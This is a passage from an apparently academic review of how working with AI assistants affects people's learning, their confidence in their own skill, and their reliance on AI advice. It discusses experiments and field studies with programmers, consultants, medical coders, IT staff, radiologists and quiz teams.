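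The trial was also smaller than planned. The preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers, who would critique and correct drafts in both rounds. Park describes a single redlining task, at the end, so there is no earlier score from which to measure each lawyer's progress. About a third of each group did not complete that task. As Lichtenberg reports, Google ran and paid for the study, and all six of Autor's co-authors work there.

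### Consultants who kept control and consultants who handed over

In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) studied how 244 management consultants divided their work with AI while solving a business problem. About 14% directed the analysis themselves and used the AI for particular parts of it, and they deepened their domain knowledge. About 27% handed the whole task to the AI and accepted its output, and they developed neither domain knowledge nor skill with AI. The rest worked back and forth with the AI throughout and mainly learned how to use it better.

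Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the AI were thus associated with different ways of working. But the consultants chose how they worked, so those who kept control may already have been more interested in the problem.

Experience may influence how much people delegate to AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often delegated, copied and pasted, and checked the results only superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so people with deadlines have a reason to delegate.

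### What separates the gains from the losses

The table leaves out Liu and colleagues' first experiment because of its uneven exclusions.

| Study | Time with AI | When the unaided test took place | Difference from people without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Part of a 15-minute session | Straight afterwards | −0.20 |
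| Liu and colleagues, reading | Part of a 13-minute session | Straight afterwards | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topics | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards | +0.27 |
| Autor and colleagues, senior lawyers | Three months | At the end | +0.45 |
| Autor and colleagues, junior lawyers | Three months | At the end | No average gain |

The most consistent pattern is that people who asked for explanations or hints did better later than people who asked for finished work. This was true of the programmers, the adults doing fractions and the undergraduates, who all chose how to use the AI. The Turkish students did not choose, and hints were still better than solutions for them.

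Effort alone is a poor guide to how much people learn. The programmers who had the AI fix their bugs spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least, and Lira and colleagues' participants learned from an example without practising. Learning seems to depend on which part of the work the AI removes. People learn to debug by dealing with errors, so an assistant that prevents or fixes the errors removes that practice. By contrast, typing out 500 words probably teaches a student little about gene editing. The undergraduates with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information, so the AI may have freed time for the part they learned from.

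Few experiments have isolated timing. The law students who benefited had used AI early on, which doesn't fit well with the common advice to try first and consult the AI later. Who controls the timing may matter more than the timing itself. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a chess-training experiment in which all learners got AI tips at key moments, but some could also ask for help whenever they liked. The extra help reduced their practice and their long-term improvement.

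Prior skill helped the senior lawyers, and Contractor and Reyes found that gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission-test scores. But general experience did not protect the programmers. More than half of them had coded for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those with AI scored lower on average than those without. They were all beginners with Trio, whereas the senior lawyers already knew their subject. Such knowledge may be what lets people learn from finished work, because it helps them see why a sentence or a line of code is good.

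All of the losses outside the Turkish classrooms appeared in sessions of about an hour or less. The tests of programming, fractions and reading came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether those losses last. Shen and Tamkin expect the losses to be larger with AI agents, which do more of the work without being asked. The programmers in their study at least had to think about what to type, and some spent several minutes writing one question.

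### Dependence instead of abandonment

The novice with the chest scans learned a little and began to ignore the AI. People who learn nothing from finished work face the opposite danger of relying on the AI too much, because they cannot do the task alone and have trouble noticing when the AI is wrong.

Within a single session, four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers went from asking the AI one or two questions to handing over all the coding, and they learned almost nothing from the second task. The chess learners are a clearer case of this reliance, because they used extra help even when they knew it was bad for their learning.

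Liu and colleagues suggest that using AI could become a self-reinforcing habit. Once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone may feel slower and harder than before, which would make the AI more attractive next time. They did not test this, since their participants could not choose to use the AI again after losing access to it.

Noy and Zhang measured later use of ChatGPT in an experiment with 453 professionals. According to a summary of their paper, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, people who had used ChatGPT for writing tasks were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their jobs two weeks later, and 1.6 times as likely after two months. But the study dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so many people may simply have discovered a useful tool. The study also doesn't connect later use with how much each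 person had learned.

To test whether failure to learn causes dependence, an experimenter could offer the AI again after the unaided test and record who opens it. If it does, the people with the lowest scores should open it most often, including for problems they could have solved alone before the experiment.

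## How people judge their own competence, and how that changes their use of advice

Whether people go back to an AI depends partly on what they think they can do without it. Learning leads them to drop advice they still need only if working with the AI makes them overestimate their own ability, and that overestimate makes them use the advice less. Most researchers have studied only one of these steps.

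Researchers have also asked people for different kinds of judgement. After a test with AI, "How many did you get right?" is about the team's performance, "How many would you get right alone?" is about unaided performance, and "How sure are you of this answer?" is about a single case. The novice with the chest scans might think the team got 17 scans right when it got 14, yet correctly guess that they would have got 13 right alone. The judgement of unaided performance matters most when people decide whether to stop using an AI, but researchers have measured it least often.

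### Overrating a score achieved with AI

The best-known evidence on the first step is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 246 people answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from American law school admission tests. They had access to ChatGPT-4o and had to send it at least one message per question. On average, they got about 13 right, 3 more than people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got about 17 right.

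Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, for which they recruited their own comparison group without AI and paid participants extra for judging their scores accurately. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Fernandes blames current AI tools for not encouraging people to reflect, so "we are not learning about our mistakes".

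Without AI, the weakest performers on such tests usually overrate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. The effect disappeared among people using ChatGPT. Koch (2026) suggests in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that this is because people judge themselves partly by what they have produced, and with AI even a weak performer produces good work. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

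All these figures concern the score a person reached with ChatGPT. They do not measure whether anyone became better at logic, or believed they had. Someone who scored 13 and guessed 17 might still have known how well they would do alone. Overrating the joint score could even be a reason to keep using the AI, since people would think they score higher with it than they do.

### Perceived understanding compared with a test

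Better evidence comes from studies that compare what people think they have learned with what they can do. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did not recognise that they had done worse in the exam as a result.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 85 students and recent graduates to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins, using one of four chatbots. An ordinary chatbot gave complete answers. Of the other three, one asked people to explain the idea back, another presented opposing views, and the third gave hints. After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher marked their answers.

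Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but earned only 1.90 marks out of 3. People who had to explain the concept back rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but earned 2.36 marks. As percentages, the ordinary group's rating was 91% and its mark was 63%, while the other group's were 83% and 79%. The conversion is rough, because rating one's understanding is not the same as predicting a mark.

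The groups had only about 20 people each. Their marks on the concept did not differ significantly, but their marks on the puzzle did, and people who got hints scored highest. Everyone in the study used AI, so the study cannot show that a chatbot inflates people's sense of understanding more than a textbook would. But it suggests that people feel they understand a complete answer whether or not they could reproduce it.

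In a more reassuring study, Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise ten fraction problems, most of them with an AI assistant that gave solutions only on request. Participants then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without it, and took the test. On average, both groups did better than they had predicted, by 0.53 of a problem for people who had practised with AI and 0.93 for people who had practised without it. The difference between the groups was not significant. If it is real, practising with AI raised people's estimates of their own ability a little, but those estimates were still slightly too low.

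Feedback may explain why these people did not overrate themselves. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, so they knew how often they had been wrong. They also knew from the start that they would take the test without AI, and many did most of the work themselves. In the group that had only the assistant, just 39% ever asked it for a complete answer. The lung-scan trainees are another encouraging exception, since their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better after they had worked with AI.

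Two randomised experiments found that AI raises confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan events and randomly chose who saw an AI's suggestions. Seeing them made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. But people were asked how confident they had been in planning that event, so those who had suggestions may have been rating the AI's help.

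Koch describes the other experiment, by Li and colleagues, in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a very confident AI stayed more confident after the AI was gone, which is closer to what the first step requires. Feedback during the task weakened the effect but did not remove it. An AI that sounds confident could leave people more confident in their own judgements without teaching them anything.

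### People who overrate their scores and reject advice

To give up an AI's advice, people have to think they are better than the AI, at least on the case in front of them; a high opinion of themselves is not enough. If working with an AI makes people more confident in both themselves and the AI, as in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, they could use its advice more, less or as much as before.

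He, Kuiper and Gadiraju ran the study that researchers cite most often on this second step. They gave 249 people logic questions with four options each. As is usual in these studies, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. Participants then guessed how many of their six final answers were right. The results below group them by whether that guess was too low, correct or too high.

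| | Guessed too low | Guessed correctly | Guessed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The 101 people who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI least, and would have scored 67% by copying its answers. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju conclude that overestimating oneself leads people to rely on AI too little.

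Part of the link between overestimation and under-reliance is built into the measure, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's real score, which makes the same guess more likely to be too high. For example, two people might both think they got four of the six right. One accepts the AI's good corrections and gets four, while the other rejects two of them and gets two. The second person counts as overestimating, although both have the same opinion of themselves.

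The RSR figures fit this explanation better than they fit overconfidence. People who cling to their own answers should at least keep the right ones when the AI is wrong. But those who guessed too high kept the smallest share of them. That is what one would expect of a group that consists largely of people with low scores, whatever they did wrong. (Only two of the six recommendations were wrong, so each person's RSR rests on two decisions at most.)

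### A tutorial meant to correct overconfidence

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also tried to change how people judged their own competence. Half the participants, chosen at random, answered four more questions as a tutorial. It showed them the right answers and, when they got one wrong, explained why their choice was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four. Everyone then answered six final questions with advice. Among people who had misjudged their first score and took the tutorial, the results changed as follows.

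| | First six questions | Last six questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Had guessed too high (50 people)** | | |
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| **Had guessed too low (37 people)** | | |
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% |
| RAIR | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.30 |

These people's guesses became more accurate, missing by 1.1 questions on average instead of 1.7. Those who had overrated themselves also used the advice somewhat better, though the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Those who had underrated themselves got much worse at using it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suspect that the tutorial gave this second group an illusion of superiority, because they learned that they were better than they had thought and saw the AI make mistakes.

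If that is right, training that shows people who underestimate themselves how able they are could make them reject AI advice that they had been using well. But chance would produce much the same pattern, as it could with the first-test scores in the bird experiment. People with a lucky first score were likely to have guessed too low, and people with an unlucky one too high, so both groups would move towards the average even without a tutorial. Their guesses would become more accurate for the same reason.

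The analysis covers only people who took the tutorial, so it cannot separate the tutorial's effect from luck. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the last six questions. They think the benefit to one group cancelled out the harm to the other, but it is at least as likely that the tutorial had little effect on either group.

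### Too much faith in oneself or too little in the AI

People who give an AI's advice too little weight may be overrating their own information or underrating the AI's. These two errors can look identical in people's behaviour but need different remedies. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) separates them in an experiment where members of the public saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each factual statement was true, then gave their own.

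A simple version of the method uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

final log-odds = *c* × log-odds from own information + *b* × log-odds from the AI

If the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, a rational person sets both weights to 1. Someone with a *c* above 1 trusts their own information too much, and someone with a *b* below 1 trusts the AI's too little. The last column shows the final estimate each set of weights would give a person who, from their own knowledge, thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true when the AI puts it at 20%. The radiologists' weights come from an earlier study of professionals.

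| | Weight on own information (*c*) | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Final probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Members of the public | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 59% |

The rational person agrees with the AI and answers "false". The member of the public and the radiologist both overrule it, the member of the public mainly because they exaggerate the strength of their own evidence, and the radiologist mainly because they ignore the AI's evidence.

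In their full analysis, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the public's overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Perfect use of both sources would raise accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time, which also suggests overconfidence.

The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. They also did not change anyone's confidence to test its effect, and overconfidence about individual statements is not quite the same as believing that one is good at checking facts. But the estimate avoids the objection about the logic questions, because it does not classify people by a score that their use of the advice had already changed.

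Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs welcome advice but overrate themselves. If so, a novice who has begun to ignore an AI would benefit more from information about their own errors than from proof of the AI's accuracy.

### Self-described experts and an AI that sometimes stays silent

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) asked 455 people to rate their own financial skills before they saw any advice, so their use of the advice could not affect the ratings. They then made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and pensions, each with two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. The AI recommended only good options, and none of the participants found out whether they or the AI had been right.

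The AI advised a random half of the participants on every decision. For the rest, it abstained on two of the middle decisions, showing only "No advice available". The researchers told this group that the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial, but it actually withheld advice at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the person's first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

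| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated skill (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When advice was constant, self-described experts accepted about half as much of it as other people did. Some of these refusals were harmless because switching from one good option to the other gained nothing. But the experts also rejected much of the advice that would have corrected a mistake.

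Self-described experts who received constant advice also seem to have rejected more of it over time. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted the advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among self-described experts whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The later gap between the two groups was significant (p = 0.013), but the decline itself was borderline (p = 0.08), and the whole analysis uses only 182 decisions. If the decline is real, people can start to reject more of an AI's advice within 15 minutes, even though it has never been wrong and nobody has told them that they are doing well.

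Wolczynski and colleagues favour the explanation that drift occurs because weighing constant advice against one's own judgement is tiring, though a growing belief that one can manage alone would also produce it. Self-described experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Abstention also raised their acceptance of its advice by 15 percentage points, but lower effort accounts for only about 2 of those points in the statistical model. Abstention did not change people's confidence in their own answers or in the AI, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

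People's reactions to the silences depended on how skilled they thought they were, not on how often their first answers were right. But the experimenters randomly assigned only the silences, and people who call themselves financial experts may differ from others in many ways, including how much they like being advised.

### Deciding whether to ask for advice

In the experiments on logic questions, factual statements and personal finance, participants saw the advice unless the AI withheld it. Colombatto and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people could choose whether to see AI advice while planning a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence before and after each task. People who were more confident in their own planning asked the AI for help less often, and people who were more confident in the AI asked more often.

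Afterwards, participants who had asked for the AI's advice were more confident in the AI, and those who had declined it were more confident in themselves. Small differences could grow this way, as they do in a competency trap. Someone who skips the advice once and is pleased with the result has a little more reason to skip it next time. Participants could be pleased with a poor plan, because nobody told them how good their plans were. But people chose whether to ask, so the study cannot show that declining advice made anyone more confident.

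Self-confidence can also help. In one experiment, the experimenters had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans, and people who relied on the AI tended to miss it. Koch also cites a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals. Those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically, while those with more confidence in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating and steering its output.

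### From learning to stopping

Researchers have tested the first step in experiments that gave some people AI and others none, or varied how confident the AI sounded, and then measured people's confidence. The evidence for the second step is nearly all correlational. People who rate their own ability highly use advice less, but none of these researchers raised that self-rating in randomly chosen people and showed that they then relied on advice less. The tutorial came closest, but it had no clear effect overall.

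No study appears to follow people from learning with an AI, to believing they have learned enough, to giving up its advice. Maier and colleagues measured learning and this belief but did not offer the AI again after the test. Schemmer and colleagues measured learning and reliance in the bird experiment but not the belief. Wolczynski and colleagues saw acceptance fall but did not test whether anyone had learned, although the AI explained the financial principles behind each recommendation. The lung-scan experiments covered learning, confidence and the use of advice, but the trainees could not choose whether to see the AI's verdict.

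An experiment on the whole chain would have to last long enough for people to learn, and let them choose not to use the AI. Before each session, participants would predict their own score without the AI and the AI's score alone. They would also occasionally take a test without the AI. If false confidence makes people stop using the AI, their predictions of their own scores should rise before they stop, even among people whose test scores have not improved. If they stop because they have learned, their test scores and predictions should rise together. If they are just tired of weighing advice, they should stop without a change in either.

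## Whether experienced workers use AI less

Most participants in the experiments on confidence were new to the task and worked with the AI for an hour or less. Workers with years in a job have had much longer to become confident. Some workplace studies find that long-serving or highly skilled staff gain less from AI or follow it less often. But practice at the task itself can have the opposite effect, and the few studies that track people over time suggest that they come to use AI more.

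### Medical coders: practice and seniority

Medical coders read patients' records and identify the conditions that affect what insurers pay. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied coders at a US company that had introduced an AI for this work. Coders who had done more of this task gained more from the AI, while senior coders gained less than their junior colleagues. The researchers attribute the smaller gain among senior coders to lower trust in the AI, probably because senior staff have broader responsibilities. In a 2023 press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS (*Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work*), Agarwal says that senior employees are better placed to use the AI but avoid it because they see the risks.

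An earlier version of the study, Wang's (2020) *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency*, gives more detail but measures experience only in years. It used records of 1.2 million charts to compare 80 coders who received the AI with 468 who did not. The AI highlighted sentences that might contain a relevant condition. It caught about 95% of the conditions, but only about 30% of its highlights were correct.

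The AI saved an average of 1.6 minutes per chart, or about 11%. It saved 2.1 minutes for coders with less than ten years in the job and no detectable time for those with more experience. The gap remained when Wang left out the first two months with the AI, so senior coders were probably not just slower to get used to it, though this check used only two months of data.

The size of the gap depends heavily on who counts as senior. The company's managers suggested ten years, and Wang also tried other thresholds.

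| Years needed to count as senior | Change for junior coders, minutes per chart | Change for senior coders, minutes per chart |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.26 | −0.79 |
| 9 | −1.25 | −0.83 |
| 10 | −2.14 | +0.12 |
| 11 | −1.64 | −0.73 |
| 12 | −1.61 | −1.44 |

The evidence that seniority reduces the benefit is weaker than it first appears. Wang considers the finding robust because the saving is statistically significant for juniors at every threshold and for seniors at none, but that doesn't show that the two groups differ. The gap between their estimated savings is by far the largest at the ten-year threshold. At eight years the estimates are less than half a minute apart, and at twelve they are almost the same.

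Coding time is also an indirect measure of reliance, because a coder who ignores the highlights and one who checks each carefully may both save no time. Senior coders with the AI found slightly more conditions per chart than before, relative to coders without it (0.06 more, a borderline result), so some of their time may have gone into useful checking.

Wang tested the role of trust by giving nine other coders different instructions for the same 100 charts. Three worked without the AI, three saw its highlights but had to review the whole chart, and three only checked what it had highlighted.

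| Instructions | Minutes per chart | Conditions found per chart |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.4 | 1.61 |
| See the highlights but review everything | 21.8 | 1.64 |
| Check only the highlights | 8.5 | 1.51 |

Coders who saw the AI's highlights but didn't rely on them took longer than coders without AI. Those who checked only the highlights were much faster but found about 6% fewer conditions. The differences in conditions found were not statistically significant, and each group had only three coders. But Wang puts the average value of a code at several thousand dollars in reimbursement. If the shortfall of a tenth of a condition per chart is real, it could cost hundreds of dollars per chart, far more than seven minutes of a coder's time. A senior coder who insists on reading the whole chart may be making a sensible choice.

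### IT support staff: ability and aversion

Experience could both improve people's judgement of advice and make them less willing to take it. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, call these effects ability and aversion. They expected ability to grow quickly at first and then level off, and aversion to keep rising. If so, people with moderate experience should benefit most from an algorithm.

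They tested this with 154 IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. The staff resolve "tickets", reports of problems such as a failed server or a forgotten password. Most problems have a standard solution, but finding it among more than 7,000 sets of instructions can take half an hour. A new tool matched each ticket to a short list of likely solutions and carried out the one the worker chose. Its top recommendation was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the staff this.

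After an hour's training, each person had four hours to resolve eight tickets. These were usually four problems, each appearing once with the tool and once without it. Staff with up to three years' experience resolved fewer tickets with the tool than without it. Those with ten years or more did about equally well either way. Only people in between did significantly better with the tool.

Both the least and the most experienced staff often turned down correct recommendations, usually by "releasing" the ticket for someone to resolve by hand later. The least experienced tended to release hard tickets. Those they released took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer than those they attempted themselves. The most experienced released both easy and hard tickets. When people attempted tickets with the tool, more experienced staff tended to resolve more of them. This pattern fits the theory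 that novices lacked ability and veterans lacked willingness, but it comes from comparing different people, and Allen and Choudhury treat it as exploratory.

In interviews, veterans said that they understood how the company's systems depended on one another and would be held responsible for any damage. One with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook." The tool showed only a short label for each solution, not the steps it would take. Veterans may have accepted its diagnosis but doubted that it would carry out the repair safely. The experiment could not separate doubts about the diagnosis from doubts about the repair.

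More senior staff also received tickets that were harder or needed higher permissions. Allen and Choudhury found the same rise and fall among mid-level staff alone, so the differences in tickets probably do not explain the whole pattern. Still, the experiment counted a released ticket as a failure. At work, releasing a ticket might only cause a delay, whereas a wrong repair on an important server could stop many people from working.

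The results complicate the idea that learning leads people to abandon AI. The newest staff rejected good advice because they knew too little to recognise it, so learning might at first make them use the tool more. Any decline in use would come years later, when they would also have taken on responsibilities that have little to do with learning.

### Skilled people who give advice little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), seeing an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but receiving contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, a result also seen in the comparison with members of the public.

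The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If the reading and the prediction are both based on the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than if they were based on different signs. Treating them as independent counts the shadow twice. Radiologists could therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still become too confident when it agreed with them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

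The experiment shows that professionals can rely too little on AI, but it does not show that experience made them do so. Showing that would require at least comparing them with less experienced radiologists on the same scans.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compares agents doing the same job, but groups them by performance rather than experience. The weakest fifth followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, the middle fifth 22% and the best fifth 18%. The best agents may have had good reason to write their own replies, and the figures do not show how many of the suggestions they did not follow would have improved their work.

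### A quiz tournament in which players could mute the AI

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 23 quiz players who were skilled, motivated and able to silence the AI. They had an average of about three years' competitive experience and formed nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew nothing about the systems at first and had to judge them by their play.

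The game had two kinds of question. On "tossups", any player or AI could buzz in and answer alone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game to stop it from buzzing. On "bonus" questions, the team agreed on a first answer, saw both its AIs' answers, even if it had muted them, and then gave a final answer.

Teams' first answers to the bonus questions were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. An AI picked at random from each pair was right 59% of the time, and even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. Teams under-relied on the AIs in 3.9% of opportunities and over-relied on them in 1.7%. Gor and colleagues also report that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time, which would put the share they missed at 5.6% rather than 3.9%, but both figures are small.

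These skilled players rejected good advice far less often than most novices in laboratory experiments did. One likely reason is that trivia players often know when they don't know an answer. On about half the questions, the teams had no first answer or little confidence in the one they had, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. A novice looking at a scan may not realize that they don't know. Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, missing the correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

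Muting shows a different pattern. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. The exception was a strong team that muted too aggressively. Across all teams, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early, so the most common mistake was to let a poor AI go on buzzing. The early decisions were bigger mistakes, coming almost ten questions too soon on average. (Gor and colleagues also say that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if the other figures are right.)

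In one game, an AI buzzed in with 90% confidence and answered "Willy Wonka" when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A single bad mistake can lead a team to give up on an AI, as the hot stove effect would predict. But teams still saw a muted AI's bonus answers, so they could discover that they had misjudged it.

Teams of middling skill came closest to relying on AI the right amount, while some strong teams relied on it too little and some weak ones too much. This resembles the pattern among IT staff, but nine teams are too few to confirm it.

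### What happens with repeated use

Over the tournament's four rounds, which lasted about two hours, teams adopted a growing share of the correct AI answers available to them. When their two AIs disagreed, the share of cases where they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Wrong final answers on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18%. Players seem to have learned about the AIs and used them more as a result.

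Some of the improvement may have other causes. Teams could pick better AIs as the tournament went on, and the questions had different themes in each game. The later games were knockout matches, so weaker teams had dropped out. The starting figure of 27% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the early questions were unusually misleading or that there were few such cases.

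Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer-support agents for much longer, after the agents' firm introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, summarises their early results from 5,179 agents. The AI raised productivity, especially among newer and less skilled agents, but did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced.

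In the published version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond report that agents followed more of the suggestions as the months passed. Longer-serving agents followed fewer at first but caught up. During outages, when they had no suggestions, agents who had worked with the AI still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. This suggests they had learned something they could use without it.

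These agents apparently learned from the AI and also came to rely on it more, which is strong evidence that learning does not always lead people to give up advice. But the result may not carry over to diagnosis. A suggested reply saves typing even for an agent who already knows the answer, so agents have a reason to keep using suggestions after learning from them. A radiologist who is sure of a diagnosis saves little by reading the AI's. Speed during an outage is also a rough measure of learning, because it does not show whether agents solved customers' problems equally well.

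### Why comparing experts with novices can mislead

The simplest way to study the effect of experience is to compare experienced workers with new ones. But if experienced workers follow an AI less, that does not mean each new worker will follow it less after a few years.

People who stay in a job differ from those who leave. Suppose a firm hires 100 agents, of whom half always follow 40% of an AI's suggestions and half always follow 20%, for an average of 30%. If the second group is better at the job and less likely to quit, the firm might have 10 people left from the first group and 40 from the second after five years. The average is then (10 × 40% + 40 × 20%) ÷ 50, or 24%. Veterans now follow the AI less than new recruits, although no agent has changed how often they follow it. This is a realistic concern for the medical coders, because Wang reports high turnover in their job.

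Mistakes have more serious consequences after a promotion. The senior coders and IT staff had more responsibility, and both groups of researchers think this made them more cautious. A newcomer who learned just as much without being promoted might keep using the AI.

Veterans also learned their work before the AI arrived. They had years to refine a way of working without it, which could keep them in a competency trap, where people stick with a method they know well even when a new one would serve them better. Someone who has used AI since their first day on the job will have different habits after ten years, and we can't infer those habits from current veterans.

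Experienced workers may also know things the AI doesn't, for example, that restarting one server will disconnect another. Those who do should give the AI's advice less weight than a newcomer should, even if both rate their own ability equally.

### Records that would show how one person changes

Allen and Choudhury call for studies that last weeks or months, as do Gor and colleagues. The medical-coding company already had much of the data such a study needs, because it recorded who coded each chart, when, and how long it took. The company would also have to record which highlights each coder looked at and accepted, and have someone check a sample of the charts to establish the correct codes.

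Researchers could then compare each person with their own earlier behaviour. A simple model would be

share of advice followed = person's usual level + effect of the month + *b* × cases done with the AI

The first term controls for lasting differences between people, so if those who like the AI leave, it would not look as if those who stay had changed their minds. The second controls for anything that affects everyone at once, such as an update to the AI. A negative *b* would mean that people follow less of the AI's advice as they gain experience with it.

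If everyone gets the AI on the same day, the researchers will have trouble separating the effect of experience with it from the effect of other changes over time. People who do more cases may also like the AI more. Introducing the AI to randomly chosen groups at different times would help, because in any given month some people would have used it for half a year and others for only a few weeks. The researchers should include both new recruits and veterans in each group, and record promotions, so that they can distinguish practice with the AI from seniority.

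Even a clear decline in the share of advice people follow could mean that they have become either more skilled or too confident. To find out which, the researchers could ask for a first answer before showing the advice on a small random sample of cases. They could also show the advice on some cases where the person had chosen not to open it. If people are learning, more of their first answers should be right, and they should still accept correct advice on the cases they get wrong. If they are giving up the AI too early, they should reject more of its correct advice on those cases, even after allowing for how hard the cases are.

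## When lower reliance reduces the team's accuracy

A short formula gives the accuracy a person loses by rejecting an AI's correct advice. It also helps determine when someone who has learned the subject can safely stop using the AI.

### A formula for team accuracy

On any case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice may both be right, both be wrong, or disagree with only one of them right. Suppose people always keep an answer that the AI agrees with. The team is then right whenever both partners are right, and wrong whenever both are wrong. If only the person is right, the team is right when the person keeps the answer, which happens at the rate RSR. If only the AI is right, the team is right when the person switches, which happens at the rate RAIR. Adding these up gives

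team accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the person right) × RSR + P(only the AI right) × RAIR

where P is the share of cases of each kind.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and makes the same assumption about agreement. The assumption is a simplification, because someone might think again after reading wrong advice and find an answer that neither the person nor the AI had at first. On questions with more than two options, the two can also be wrong in different ways.

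Berger and colleagues' ten datasets give realistic values. They cover more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right on 77% of cases. On 21% of cases only the AI was right, and people switched to its answer 34% of the time. On 13% only the person was right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. Both must therefore have been right on about 56% of cases, and people alone on about 69%. The formula gives

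0.56 + 0.13 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.34 = 0.735

or about 73.5%, which is better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone. The figure is approximate because it averages very different tasks. By the same arithmetic, rejecting good corrections cost these teams about 14 percentage points, while accepting the AI's errors cost them less than 3.

People were capable of making many of those corrections. When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, a second person who had not seen the advice chose the right answer 71% of the time. The first person switched to the right answer about half as often.

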